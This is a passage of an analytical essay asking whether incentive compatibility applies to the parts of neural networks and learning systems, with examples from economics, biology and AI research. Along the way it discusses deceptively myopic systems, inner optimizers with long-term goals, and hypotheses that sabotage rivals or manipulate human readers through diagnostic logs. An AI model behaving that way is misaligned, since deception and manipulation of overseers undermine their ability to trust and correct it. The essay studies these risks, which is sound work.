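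Suppose a hypothesis that manipulates the data loses 0.1 in log score each round compared with a parasite that otherwise predicts equally well. Its weight relative to the parasite is multiplied by e^−0.1 each round, a drop of about 10%. A manipulator that began with ten times the parasite's weight would lose that lead after about 23 rounds. Eventually it would have too little weight to affect the predictions, so it couldn't manipulate anything. This seems to answer the objection, at least for methods that score every hypothesis on the same data, whichever hypothesis influenced it.

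A stronger objection is that far-sighted systems may be simpler. Ignoring some of one's own influence is an odd computation, so a learning process that favours simple solutions might find a system that accounts for all of its influence. Such a system could also look short-sighted during training, either because it discounts the future or because it is deliberately deceptive. Demski answered that manipulators lose in the limit if training discourages them, even if they are common earlier on. But real training stops well before any limit, so this answer doesn't rule out the risk in practice.

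### Blocking the signal from later words

Language models offer a cleaner test of short-sightedness, because an engineer can switch part of it on and off. A transformer predicts the next word at each position in a text, and later positions can read what the network computed at earlier ones. Under ordinary training, an error in predicting the twentieth word therefore sends a gradient back to the computation at the fifth, so the network can learn to compute things there that help with later predictions.

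Wu, Morris and Levine tested how much this matters in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024) by training models while blocking the gradients from later predictions to earlier positions. Later positions could still use the earlier results, but the computation at each position was trained only on that position's own prediction.

"Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?" contrasts two explanations for why results computed at earlier positions are useful at later ones. In pre-caching, the model computes something at an earlier position because it will help a later prediction, even though it doesn't help the current one. In the "breadcrumbs" explanation, whatever helps the current prediction also happens to be useful at later positions. Blocking gradients from later losses to earlier positions should hurt later predictions a lot if pre-caching is important, and very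 little if breadcrumbs suffice.

The study found clear evidence of pre-caching on an artificial task built to reward preparation. On ordinary text, the results fitted the breadcrumbs hypothesis better, although pre-caching increased with model size. This result is more favourable to short-sighted training than the one Wang and colleagues got from their image modules, where the early parts discarded detail that the later parts needed.

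Part of the explanation may be that neighbouring predictions in a text need similar information. In an induction circuit, for example, the later head uses the mark that the early head leaves on B. But this mark records the previous word, which also helps to predict the word after B, so training on ordinary text could produce it even with the later gradients blocked. In contrast, the simplified transformer that learned induction from the final item alone made no predictions at earlier positions, so blocking the gradients would remove those positions' only training signal.

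Where the needs of current and later predictions differ, a position trained only on its own prediction can't be expected to help with a later one too, for the same reason that separate losses produced conflicts between layers. Pre-caching grows with model size, which suggests that larger models have more to gain from preparing for later predictions, or more spare capacity to do so.

### Planning a rhyme

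Studies of a trained model's internal workings give more direct evidence of preparation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic examined how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In one couplet, the first line ended with "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit", and it ended that line with "rabbit".

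The researchers then changed those activations. When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended with "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green". A representation at the line break therefore influenced both the final word and the words leading up to it. This is good evidence of planning in the ordinary sense of choosing a goal before the steps to reach it.

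This doesn't conflict with the finding that breadcrumbs explain much of what smaller models do. The ordinary training signal reaches the line break from every later word, so it can reward a plan directly. A plan may also help predict the next word, since a line that will end in "rabbit" is likely to start differently from one that will end in "green". The experiment shows that the model prepares its rhymes, but not which of these signals led it to do so.

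### An outer loop that counts later effects

Training can also stop being short-sighted when engineers add another selection process around it. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike studied this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system changes the data it will later receive, as when a recommendation program changes what its users like.

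The researchers built simple tests in which a learner repeatedly chose between an action that gave more immediate reward and one that sacrificed some of that reward to improve its next situation. The designer wanted the short-sighted choice. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worse performers with copies of the better ones. With this loop, learners sometimes began making the far-sighted choice, even though the inner training signal still covered only the immediate reward.

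The rent example shows how this can happen. A learner that gives up 0.1 at every step to gain 1.0 at the next has a net gain of about 0.9 per step over a long run. The inner signal penalises each loss of 0.1, but the outer loop compares total scores, and the learner that keeps accepting the loss has the higher total.

Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners among different copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't stay in the conditions it created. With 20 learners taking turns, all of them benefit about equally from one learner's sacrifice, and the one that made it ends up 0.1 behind the rest, so the outer loop doesn't favour it. Learners that had failed the tests passed them under this scheme.

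The result also bears on a disagreement in the comments on *Partial Agency*. One commenter had suggested that evolutionary algorithms, which repeatedly copy and vary the best-scoring candidates, would tend to produce far-sighted systems, and later withdrew the argument after discussing it with Demski. The tests suggest that the answer depends on the set-up. Selection can favour far-sighted behaviour if each candidate keeps the environment it has changed, and stops favouring it if the benefits spread evenly to its rivals. (Whether selection of this kind also gives a component something at stake is a further question.)

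The horizon therefore depends on how designers select among trained programs as well as on the loss. Suppose an engineer trains ten versions of a recommendation program on immediate clicks and, after a month, keeps the one with the most clicks. This adds a month-long horizon without changing the loss, and the version kept may be one that made its users more predictable.

### A short-sighted signal and a short-sighted computation

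The word "myopic" can describe either how a component learns or what it computes. The early head in the induction circuit is myopic only in the second sense. It learns from its effects on later predictions, but its computation just copies information from the previous position and doesn't represent any later prediction.

Training only for immediate accuracy could still produce a component that compares possible futures. Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict a chess master's next move and scores each prediction separately, so the score doesn't depend on any later move in the game. The master chose the move by thinking several turns ahead, so a network that did the same might predict it better.

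Local incentive compatibility concerns only the training signal. If it holds and a component's updates follow the immediate rate of gain, benefits that arrive later won't push the component away from the intended behaviour. Blocking gradients narrows the signal further, and context swapping keeps an outer loop from widening it again. None of these methods checks what the component computes. An inner optimizer with long-term goals could receive the same updates as a harmless predictor as long as the two gave the same answers and responded to small changes in their weights in the same way.

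## Whether a payoff requires a preference

Results about bidders, residents and neurons all start from a payoff. Some readers will object to this step because "best for themselves", in the definition of incentive compatibility, seems to mean best by the participants' own preferences. If components have no preferences, the definition doesn't apply to them.

It seems safe to say that most components have no preferences. The claim that a payoff requires a preference is more doubtful. A person's preferences rank the alternatives and give a designer reason to expect behaviour to follow that ranking, but something other than a preference might do both. Whether a payoff requires a preference also depends partly on what a preference is, which economists and philosophers still dispute.

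### Preferences as summaries of choices

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, argue that standard economics makes no claims about minds. In their view, "utility maximization" and "choice" mean the same thing. Saying that a bidder prefers a painting to $80 just means that the bidder would take the painting if offered either. No medical examination could measure somebody's aversion to risk, because only choices reveal it. A theory inspired by brain scans adds something only if it predicts new choices, and economists can test it on those choices.

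This view has some solid mathematical support. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) traces it to Paul Samuelson, who tried in 1938 to remove utility from economics and work only from observable choices. Hendrik Houthakker later found a consistency condition under which choices behave exactly as if a utility function had produced them. A person violates this condition if they pick only tea from a menu of tea and coffee, but only coffee from a menu of tea, coffee and water. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite record of choices.

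On this reading it doesn't matter what process produced the choices, so a component could qualify. But we have to specify the menu, the set of options it chooses from. Suppose the loss as a function of one weight has a shallow minimum at 0 and a deeper one at 3. Training ends at 0 from some starting points and at 3 from others. If the menu contains every possible value of the weight, the component has picked different options from the same menu, and a behaviourist would have to call it indifferent between a worse result and a better one.

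A smaller menu, limited to nearby weights, avoids this. In the two-unit chain, the hidden weight starts at 0.5, and the options 0.45, 0.50 and 0.55 give losses of about 0.151, 0.125 and 0.101. Gradient descent moves to 0.55, which has the lowest loss. With small enough steps on a fixed loss, it keeps moving to lower losses, so its choices are consistent.

Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues similarly about people. Critics of the theory say that nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing the chooser's beliefs. In Thoma's example, which Beck repeats, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi, thinking it is avocado. Thoma accepts that economists must describe the options as the chooser understands them, but maintains that a preference is still only a pattern of choice among those options.

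### Preferences as causes of choices

Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds that a preference is a person's overall ranking of the alternatives, and that it causes choices only together with beliefs. Hausman's best argument comes from game theory. If one player moves first and a second player then picks the outcome, the first player needs to rank outcomes that only the second can choose between. A theory that limits preferences to a player's own choices therefore can't define the game.

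The same problem arises in the second-price auction. A bidder chooses their own bid but not the highest rival bid, so in the earlier table they pick a row but not a column. The strong grade of incentive compatibility compares bids within one column, and the bidder could in principle choose between those bids. The Bayesian grade averages across columns, so it depends on how much better it is to win against a rival bid of $60 than against one of $80. A behaviourist can reply that the bidder would reveal this by choosing between suitable lotteries. Hausman answers that to predict what somebody would choose if they believed they had the choice is already to describe a state of mind.

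The same choices can also have several explanations. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, discuss Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who takes the medium apple from a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one is gone. The guest is politely avoiding the biggest apple, which explains choices that otherwise look inconsistent. A guest with strange tastes in apples could make the same choices. The blog post *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015) gives an example from finance, where share prices could swing because investors' attitudes to risk change or because their expectations are irrational. Economists can't tell which from prices alone, but they might be able to with surveys of expectations.

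Dietrich and List conclude that preferences are real because the best theories of economic decisions need them, just as physicists believe in electrons because their best theories need them. Gul and Pesendorfer would say that the economic theories need preferences only as a convenient summary of choices. But it would be odd to apply that standard to economics and not to physics, where electrons could also be called a convenient summary of observations.

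Some positions fall in between. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) answers the complaint that a pattern of choices can't explain the choices in it by arguing that an explanation can work by unifying many cases instead of naming a cause. In *What Preferences Really Are*, Angner (2018) argues that economists don't need an explicit definition of preference.

The mentalist view leaves more room for components to have preferences than it first appears to, because nobody in this debate holds that a preference requires brain tissue. Dietrich and List identify mental states largely by their function, with beliefs representing the world and preferences motivating action. Hausman accepts Francesco Guala's argument that committees, animals and robots may have preferences in the sense of dispositions that depend on beliefs.

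Most components would still fail, because they don't have separate states for belief and preference. If Sam learns that the green paste is wasabi, Sam's belief changes but the preference stays the same, and Sam puts the spoon down. Balduzzi calls model neurons rational because they maximise a score, but nothing in a connection's single weight separates a belief from a preference. An inner optimizer, with a goal and a model of how to reach it, would have both.

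### A sieve with preferences

The behaviourist reading has the opposite fault of attributing preferences to nearly everything. A sieve that always drops the smaller of two stones satisfies Houthakker's condition, because its "choices" fit a complete and consistent ranking of stones by size.

Schipper (2009), in *How Mindless is Standard Economics Really?*, makes this point with a black box that selects x over y. Gul and Pesendorfer define welfare as whatever an individual would choose, so an economist who sees only the selection must conclude that the box is better off with x. The box turns out to contain a machine. Schipper also replaces "agent" with "machine" throughout a passage on temptation from an older paper by Gul and Pesendorfer, so that it describes a machine that craves a hamburger and visits a vegetarian restaurant to protect itself.

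Schipper shows that for any finite set of human choices, some machine would make the same ones. There is also no general procedure for deciding whether an arbitrary machine has a preference relation, because a machine might run some other program first and choose only if that program stops, and no procedure can always tell whether a program will stop. This second result matters little here, because Schipper proves that such a procedure does exist under a time limit, and a layer finishes its calculation in a fixed number of steps. An analyst can check a component's "choices" on any finite list of menus, but passing the check would show no more about the component than the sieve example did about the sieve.

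However, the black box seems absurd mainly because Gul and Pesendorfer tie welfare to choice. Saying that a chess program plays to win is useful and doesn't imply that winning is good for the program. Predicting behaviour under a set of rules requires only claims about what a system acts to achieve.

### Markets and brains without minds

Economists have studied market participants that have no preferences. In *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (1993), Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced human traders with programs that made random bids and offers. In one version, the programs could bid or ask any price in the permitted range. In another, the market's rules stopped buyers from bidding above the value assigned to them and sellers from asking less than their cost. Gode and Sunder measured efficiency as the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders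 realized.

| Traders | Efficiency across five markets |
|---|---|
| Random, no constraint | 49% to 90% |
| Random, no trading at a loss | 97% to 99.9%, average 98.7% |
| People | 90% to 100% |

Keeping buyers from bidding above their own value makes the higher-value buyer more likely to win, even when bids are random. Suppose two buyers value an item at $100 and $60, each bids once at random, and the higher bid wins. If both draw their bids from the same range, the $100 buyer wins half the time. If each draws from zero up to their own value, the $100 buyer wins 70% of the time. In a bigger market, many of the mistakes replace one trader with another who has a similar value, so little value is lost.

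So a market can allocate goods well even if none of its traders has a preference. But this isn't incentive compatibility, because the traders don't pursue their payoffs. A buyer who bids at random and has a value of $100 may bid $95 when $61 would have won. A buyer who cared about money would behave differently, and the experiment doesn't test whether the market's rules would still allocate goods well with such buyers. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten also found in 1997 that random traders' prices can settle far from the equilibrium price when supply and demand aren't symmetrical.

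Ricardo Alonso, Isabelle Brocas and Juan Carrillo come closer in *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (2014). They model the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems that perform different tasks. Each system has private information about how much it needs, and its payoff depends only on how well it does its own task.

Suppose there are 10 units to divide, two systems need 6 each, and spare units are useless to them. If the coordinator shares the units in proportion to the requests, each system gets 5 when both request the 6 they need. If one system exaggerates and requests 9, it benefits, because it gets 9/15 of the total, which is exactly the 6 it needs, and the other system gets 4.

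Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo find that the best mechanism caps what a system can receive, and that the cap falls as the other system's request rises. In the example, the cap could be 10 minus the other system's request, with a minimum of 5. Both systems then get 5, and a request for 9 would still bring 5. If the other system requests only 3, the cap rises to 7 and the first system gets its full 6. A system's request never changes its own cap, just as a bid in a second-price auction never sets the price that bidder pays.

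This is real mechanism design, with a payoff, private information and rules that make misreporting useless. The mathematics doesn't require a brain system to want anything. But the model does assume that requests shift toward whatever earns a higher payoff, so under proportional sharing the systems would learn, evolve or otherwise come to request too much. If their requests stayed at 6 under any rule, there would be no excessive requests for the cap to prevent.

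### Magnets in equilibrium

*Neural networks and games* (Neary, November 2026) shows how little the mathematics of payoffs requires. It studies Hopfield networks, which store patterns and recover them from damaged copies. Each unit is in state +1 or −1. It adds up its neighbours' states, each multiplied by the weight of the connection, plus a fixed bias. It then switches to +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The connections are symmetric, so two connected units affect each other equally strongly.

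Neary gives every unit a payoff equal to its state times that total. Switching to match the sign of the total is then a best response. When a unit switches, its payoff changes by the same amount as one function for the whole network, called the potential, which is the network's energy with the sign reversed:

potential = sum over connected pairs of (weight × state × state) + sum over units of (bias × state)

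Neary proves that these networks are equivalent to two-action games with a potential of this quadratic form. The stable states of the networks are the Nash equilibria of the games.

The players in Neary's game choose states, whereas those in Schuurmans and Zinkevich's game choose the weights. Neary's weights and biases are fixed as part of the rules, and the designer sets them so that each pattern worth storing is an equilibrium. Neary calls this a mechanism design problem, unusual in that the designer doesn't care whether the equilibria are good for the players.

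In Neary's example, four units stand in a row and the designer wants to store two patterns, all plus and all minus. Units 1 and 2 switch to plus only if more than three quarters of their neighbours are plus. For units 3 and 4, more than one quarter is enough. Both patterns are stable, but so is an unintended third, in which the first two units are minus and the last two are plus. If the network starts from all minus with unit 4 flipped by mistake, it recovers the stored pattern half the time and otherwise ends in the unintended one, depending on whether unit 3 or unit 4 updates first.

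The example also shows that the units have no welfare for a designer to consider. Neary gives two sets of payoffs that fit this network. In one, neighbours earn points for matching. The other is the state-times-total formula. Adding up all four units' payoffs gives different verdicts:

| States of units 1 to 4 | Wanted? | Potential | Total payoff from matching | Total payoff from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
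| + + + + | Yes | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| − − − − | Yes | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 |
| − − + + | No | 1 | 3 | 1.25 |

All three patterns are equally good for the units under the first set of payoffs, but the unwanted pattern is worse for them under the second. Both sets predict the same switches because they differ only in amounts that a unit's own state can't affect. The network's behaviour therefore determines what a unit gains by switching, but not how well off it is.

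If being in equilibrium is enough to have incentives, then magnets have incentives too. Hopfield borrowed the energy function from the physics of magnetic materials, in which each atom points up or down and affects which way its neighbours point. A cold magnet that has settled into a stable pattern is in Nash equilibrium by the same theorem. A ball at the bottom of a bowl is also in equilibrium if we treat it as the only player in a game where its payoff is minus its height.

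Betteti, Retnaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Competition, Stability, and Functionality in Excitatory-Inhibitory Neural Circuits*, extend the idea to networks whose connections aren't symmetric, as in real brains. Such networks generally have no single energy that all the neurons lower together, so the researchers give each neuron its own energy and describe the neuron as a "selfish agent". But they derive that energy by working out what the equation for the neuron's activity would minimise. A payoff derived this way always fits the behaviour, so the fit is no evidence that the neuron pursues anything.

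A network's training loss is different because the engineer writes it down before training begins. Training can fail to reduce it, and the engineer can replace it without changing the component. The sieve and Betteti and colleagues' neurons have no payoff with these properties.

### Incentives in causal diagrams

Causal models suggest a standard that requires less than a full human preference but more than an equilibrium. *Agent Incentives* (Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable is a decision, a utility or a fact about the world. Roughly, a decision-maker has an "instrumental control incentive" over a variable if influencing it is a way of changing the utility. Such an incentive is possible only if arrows lead from the decision through that variable to the utility.

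In one example, a program chooses which posts to show people and earns utility from clicks. Posts affect opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program has an incentive to influence opinions. The designer can remove this incentive by instead rewarding clicks predicted from the users' original opinions. The program can still change their opinions, but doing so no longer affects its utility.

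The definition doesn't refer to preferences, so it can apply to a component. In the two-unit chain, we can treat the hidden weight as the decision and the negative loss as the utility. The path from the weight to the utility runs through the final output, so the component has an incentive to control that output. In Wang and colleagues' split image network, an early module affects the later modules' answers, but its local loss doesn't depend on them, so it has no incentive to control them. This is consistent with the early modules discarding useful detail.

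The definition is limited because it concerns the best possible policy, and gradient descent may get stuck at a worse one. The analyst also decides which variable is the utility, so the analyst could draw a diagram for the ball in the bowl as easily as for the program.

Zachary Kenton, Ramana Kumar and colleagues address the second problem in *Discovering Agents* (2022) by proposing that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. A thermostat wired by mistake to a cooler fails this test because it keeps switching the cooler on when the room is cold, whereas a person would soon switch it off. They turn the idea into a procedure for identifying which variables in a system are decisions and which are utilities, by changing how variables depend on one another and checking what adapts.

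In a symmetric Hopfield network, one weight governs both how a unit affects its neighbour and how the neighbour affects the unit, so changing the unit's effects also changes its input. This test separates the two. If an engineer changes only the outgoing weight, the unit's switching rule stays the same, because the rule depends on the unit's input and not on how its state affects other units. The unit would behave differently only if the resulting changes in its neighbours later altered its input.

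### Before and after the weights freeze

A component passes during training because its updates depend on what later units do with its output. If the chain's output weight were −1 instead of 1, the hidden unit would receive the same input, but the next update would lower its weight from 0.5 to 0.35 instead of raising it. With the output weight held at −1, training would continue until the hidden weight reached −1, where the network is exactly right.

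After training, the engineer freezes the weights. The hidden unit now multiplies its input by the same number whatever the output unit does with the result. If the engineer reverses the output weight, the network's answer becomes badly wrong, but the hidden unit's behaviour doesn't change. The hidden unit therefore fails Kenton and colleagues' test for the same reason as the thermostat. The result is similar under Everitt and colleagues' definition, because the diagram has no decision left in it once the weight is fixed. The incentive explains how the weight got its value during training.

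Frozen components can look more responsive than this. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), Thomas McGrath, Matthew Rahtz and colleagues disabled single attention layers in trained language models and found that later layers often partly compensated. Each later layer was still applying the same fixed formula, but to a different input. The experiment doesn't apply the test to these layers, because the effects of their own output hadn't changed.

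A whole frozen model can pass the test even when its parts fail. If a capable language model is told in the middle of a text game that "left" now moves the player right, it will start writing "right" to move the player left. It can do this without any change to its weights because the message describes the new effect. A component could pass in the same way if it received information about the effects of its output and used that information to choose what to output. An inner optimizer might do this, and it would then have something close to the belief and the preference that Hausman requires.

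The rhyming experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku comes close to testing for this, but in the wrong direction. The researchers changed the planned rhyme and saw the line change. The test would require changing how the plan affects the line, giving the model some sign of that change, and checking whether it picks a different plan.

A ball rolling downhill remains an awkward case because people often picture gradient descent that way. If the ball's height counts as an effect of its position, then reshaping the ground changes that effect and the ball rolls somewhere else, so it arguably passes the test. But a component in training can respond to more distant effects than the ball can. Suppose somebody wants the ball to ring a bell at the far side of the bowl. Connecting the bell does nothing to the ball, which will move only if the ground under it is tilted. A component in training will adjust to a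 distant result if the engineer puts that result into the loss and gradients can flow back from it, however many layers lie in between. Engineers can therefore base a payoff on distant results and expect the component's weights to follow it, whether or not the component prefers anything. This holds only while training continues, and only if the training procedure counts as part of the system being tested.

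## Whether selection gives components interests of their own

An engineer who writes a loss gives a component a payoff, but the payoff is the engineer's choice and the component has nothing riding on it. An argument from evolution suggests that training could also give a component a stake that nobody chose:

1. Training strengthens some of a network's internal patterns and weakens others.
2. The patterns with the most influence at the end are mostly those whose own effects led training to strengthen them.
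3. Those patterns therefore tend to do whatever strengthens them.
4. So each one has a stake in whatever strengthens it, whether or not it prefers anything.

This kind of stake is a de facto interest. An outcome matters to a component only in the sense that selection favours components that bring it about. If components had such interests, they could conflict with one another or with the designer's aims, and there would be something for incentive compatibility to rule out.

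There is some direct evidence that training strengthens useful parts. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) reports an experiment that treated each unit in a network's last hidden layer as a small classifier. Units that predicted well on their own ended up with larger weights in the final layer.

This doesn't prove that the units got large weights because they were useful. Under backpropagation, a unit that starts with an outgoing weight of 2 gets twice the training signal of one that starts with 1, and may become the better classifier for that reason.

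### Firms that never aimed at profit

Economists have long had the same trouble separating merit from luck in business. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that they can often predict which practices will spread without separating the two. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended. In one example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has filling stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving. If the filling stations move to another road, the traffic moves too, although no traveller has changed course.

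Alchian applies this to wages. Suppose firms sell a batch of goods for $240. Firm A uses ten days of labour and $100 of machinery per batch, and firm B uses five days and $160. At a wage of $10 a day, their costs are $200 and $210, so both make money. At $15, the costs are $250 and $235, so A loses $10 a batch and eventually closes. The average firm now uses less labour, even if neither manager ever adjusts it.

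The argument works because firms differ, losses remove some of them, and the rest behave as before. It predicts how the set of firms will change without requiring any firm to change or have interests. It also suggests a version of incentive compatibility for things without preferences, in which no variant that departs from the intended behaviour should outgrow the variants that comply.

Alchian warns that survival doesn't prove skill. The mathematician Émile Borel imagined a million pairs of Parisians tossing coins once a second for eight hours a day, with each pair stopping when both players had won equally often. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, purely by chance. A large network could easily contain a few patterns that became influential the same way.

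Sidney Winter later objected that if a firm didn't make its profits on purpose, other firms can't learn from it how to make them, so selection has nothing to pass on. This objection is weaker for training, because each update starts from the weights the previous update produced.

### Bacteria as employees

Biologists have applied the economics of employment contracts to bacteria. Peas and beans house bacteria called rhizobia in small root swellings known as nodules. The plant feeds the bacteria, and they supply it with nitrogen. A strain that took the food without supplying nitrogen, which biologists call cheating, might grow faster, so it isn't obvious why the arrangement lasts.

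Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2010), in *Economic contract theory tests models of mutualism*, compared two explanations of mutualism. Under host sanctions, the plant punishes cheats, even though this does it some harm. Under partner fidelity feedback, a healthy plant has more to give back, and it cuts off whatever isn't worth feeding. *Let the right one in* distinguishes the two by origin, since a sanction evolved to maintain the partnership, while partner fidelity feedback is a general-purpose response to setbacks. The Harvard Gazette's *I'll get mine, Jack* (2010) says that under the feedback explanation, a cheating partner is like infertile soil.

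Some made-up numbers show how to tell them apart. Suppose a nodule costs the plant 3 to feed.

| Situation | Value of the nodule's nitrogen | Feedback predicts | Sanctions predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacteria work, poor soil | 5 | Keep | Keep |
| Bacteria slack a little, poor soil | 4 | Keep | Close, at a cost of 1 |
| Bacteria stop working | 0 | Close | Close |
| Bacteria work, rich soil | 2 | Close | Keep, if only cheating triggers closure |

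The last row is the most useful because the bacteria in that case have not cheated. Weyl and colleagues say that plants shut down nodules when they can get nitrogen more easily from the soil. They found that the published data on rhizobia, and on yucca plants and the moths that pollinate them, fitted feedback rather than sanctions. Their model also suggested that sanctions were unlikely to evolve from scratch.

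Part of the dispute that followed was over the word "sanction". In *Reply to Kiers et al*, Weyl, Frederickson and colleagues (2011) wrote that their critics agreed that the plant is just distributing resources efficiently and that any harm to cheats is a side effect, but still called this a sanction.

Gradient descent works more like feedback than like sanctions, because an update doesn't depend on why a unit stopped being useful. Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If one unit makes another redundant, the redundant unit's weights can then shrink toward zero even if its output is as good as before.

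Feedback works best when the plant can respond to its partners separately. It can close one nodule and feed the next. But a yucca may drop a flower that cheating moths have damaged, and any honest moth that laid eggs in the same flower loses them too. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* has a formula for this problem:

feedback = R × own help × x + (1 − R) × average help × x

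Here x is the benefit to the host from each unit of help, and R measures how closely related the microbes on one host are. If x is 3, the microbe loses 1 for each unit of help it gives, and the host returns the whole benefit, then extra help benefits the microbe only when R is above one-third. Otherwise too much of the reward goes to unrelated neighbours.

Backpropagation effectively fixes R at 1. Each weight's update reflects the weight's whole effect on the loss, so training on a shared loss doesn't favour units that contribute little and rely on their neighbours. The dilution in the rent argument arises only for effects that the gradient leaves out.

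Selection on hosts can favor cooperation from their symbionts even when the two have opposing interests. In *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, every genetic change that benefits one partner harms the other, but symbionts can still evolve toward cooperation because selection among hosts ultimately determines which symbionts survive.

It makes sense to talk about a bacterium's interests here because bacteria reproduce. Biologists can count a strain's descendants separately from the plant's, and a strain can do well while the plant does badly. A unit trained on a shared loss has no separate score of this kind.

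### When a part has more than a function

A part can exist because of selection and still have no goals. Okasha (2022) says in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that traits have functions while whole organisms have goals. A meerkat's warning call has the function of alerting other meerkats, but the meerkat, not the call, wants to warn them. Okasha accepts describing an organism as if it had goals only if its traits evolved to serve one overall end, a condition called unity of purpose.

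This unity sometimes breaks down. Some male fruit flies carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. The flies produce far fewer viable sperm, but all of those sperm carry the X, so the genes spread even though they harm the fly. An ant infected with a certain liver fluke climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep, the fluke's next host, may eat it. A biologist could not explain this behavior by assuming that everything the ant does serves the ant.

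Genes are the closest biological counterpart to components. In a review of Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), Wilson reports Okasha's view that genes neither pursue goals nor adjust flexibly to circumstances. The case for treating a gene as an agent therefore rests on traits that evolved because they helped the gene. In some plants, for example, mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making pollen. Blocking pollen helps those genes spread, so it makes more sense as their goal than as the plant's.

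Wilson doubts that such cases require us to adopt the gene's point of view. We could just as well say that the plant tolerates a fault in its machinery, since we treat people as single agents even when their aims conflict.

By Okasha's standard, a component needs more than a useful role to have interests of its own. The early head in an induction circuit has the function of marking the item that follows another. To have an interest, it would also need a feature that training strengthened because it helped the head, even if it harmed the network. The parasitic rules in Holland's classifier systems had such a feature, since they collected money without contributing anything. Nothing in a single shared loss favours such features, and the better training works, the more a network resembles an organism whose parts all serve the same goal.

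### Selection by comparison

Holland's parasites could prosper because each rule had its own balance. Conflict can also arise when selection compares parts with one another. *Pruning as Evolution* (2026) applies this kind of selection to groups of parameters, in order to find the ones a network can do without. The standard equation for it, which the paper uses as a baseline, is called replicator dynamics:

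growth of a group = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

If two groups each have half the total and their fitnesses are 0.3 and 0.1, the average fitness is 0.2. The first group then grows at a rate of 0.05 and the second shrinks at the same rate, although both are useful. *Pruning as Evolution* describes fitness as a local selection signal, not a utility that anything maximises. Even so, either group could gain by lowering the other's fitness.

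Ordinary gradient descent doesn't make parts compete in this way. In the two-unit chain, a single update raised both weights, and neither had to shrink for the other to grow.

Bayesian learning, by contrast, compares its parts. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis a share of its confidence and forecasts with the weighted average of their predictions. After each outcome, it multiplies each share by the probability that the hypothesis gave that outcome, then rescales the shares to add up to one. Suppose two hypotheses have equal shares and both give the actual outcome a probability of 0.8. The table shows what happens if the first hypothesis can influence the data.

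| What the first hypothesis does | Probability from the first | Probability from the second | First one's new share | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Makes the data easier for both | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Makes the data harder, especially for its rival | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Helping both hypotheses does not raise the first one's share. Sabotaging the other hypothesis raises it from 0.5 to 0.67, even though the first hypothesis's own forecast gets worse and the combined forecast falls from 0.8 to 0.45. Repeating the sabotage raises the share to 0.8 after the second round and 0.89 after the third. The combined forecast improves as the other hypothesis loses share, but it never exceeds 0.6.

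Bayesian learning satisfies the selection version of incentive compatibility when no hypothesis can influence the data. The shares depend on log scores, and the log score is proper, so on average no hypothesis's share grows faster than the share of one that assigns the true probabilities. The sabotage violates that condition because it changes the data, just as the forecaster who could guarantee rain could change the weather.

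Demski has described this problem, borrowing the phrase "evolving to extinction" from biology. A gene that made the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers, could spread while the species declined. In Demski's version, each hypothesis can also write messages in a diagnostic log that people read. A hypothesis could gain share by printing messages that lead people to do something only that hypothesis predicts. Demski adds that the problem can arise without a log if the forecasts themselves affect events.

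In the earlier Solomonoff example, the manipulator lost to parasites because they shared the benefit without sacrificing anything for it. Here the manipulator wins because its rivals suffer more of the harm than it does.

A reader asked what it could mean for a hypothesis to "want" a better score. Demski answered that hypotheses with better scores tend to gain weight, so the influential ones are more likely to carry out strategies that achieve better scores. This gives hypotheses only a de facto interest in scoring well.

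Another reader asked how parts of a network could compete over a fixed training set. Demski agreed that the argument doesn't apply if the training data give no opportunity for manipulation, and said it matters most for systems that keep learning while in use. A third reader considered systems that choose their own training examples, where subnetworks might compete to bring in examples on which they do well. But a subnetwork that does especially well on real examples must contain information that the rest of the network lacks, so this competition looks harmless unless the system can create the facts it is tested on.

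### Networks with gates and routers

Some networks do divide a fixed total among their parts. In a gated network, a component called the gate sets each subnetwork's share of the final forecast, and the shares add up to one. Suppose the gate turns scores into shares with the usual softmax function and training minimises the log loss. Each subnetwork's score then moves in proportion to the share Bayes' rule would give it after the outcome, minus its current share. In the sabotage example, the first subnetwork's score is pushed up by 0.67 − 0.5 = 0.17, and the other's is pushed down by the same amount.

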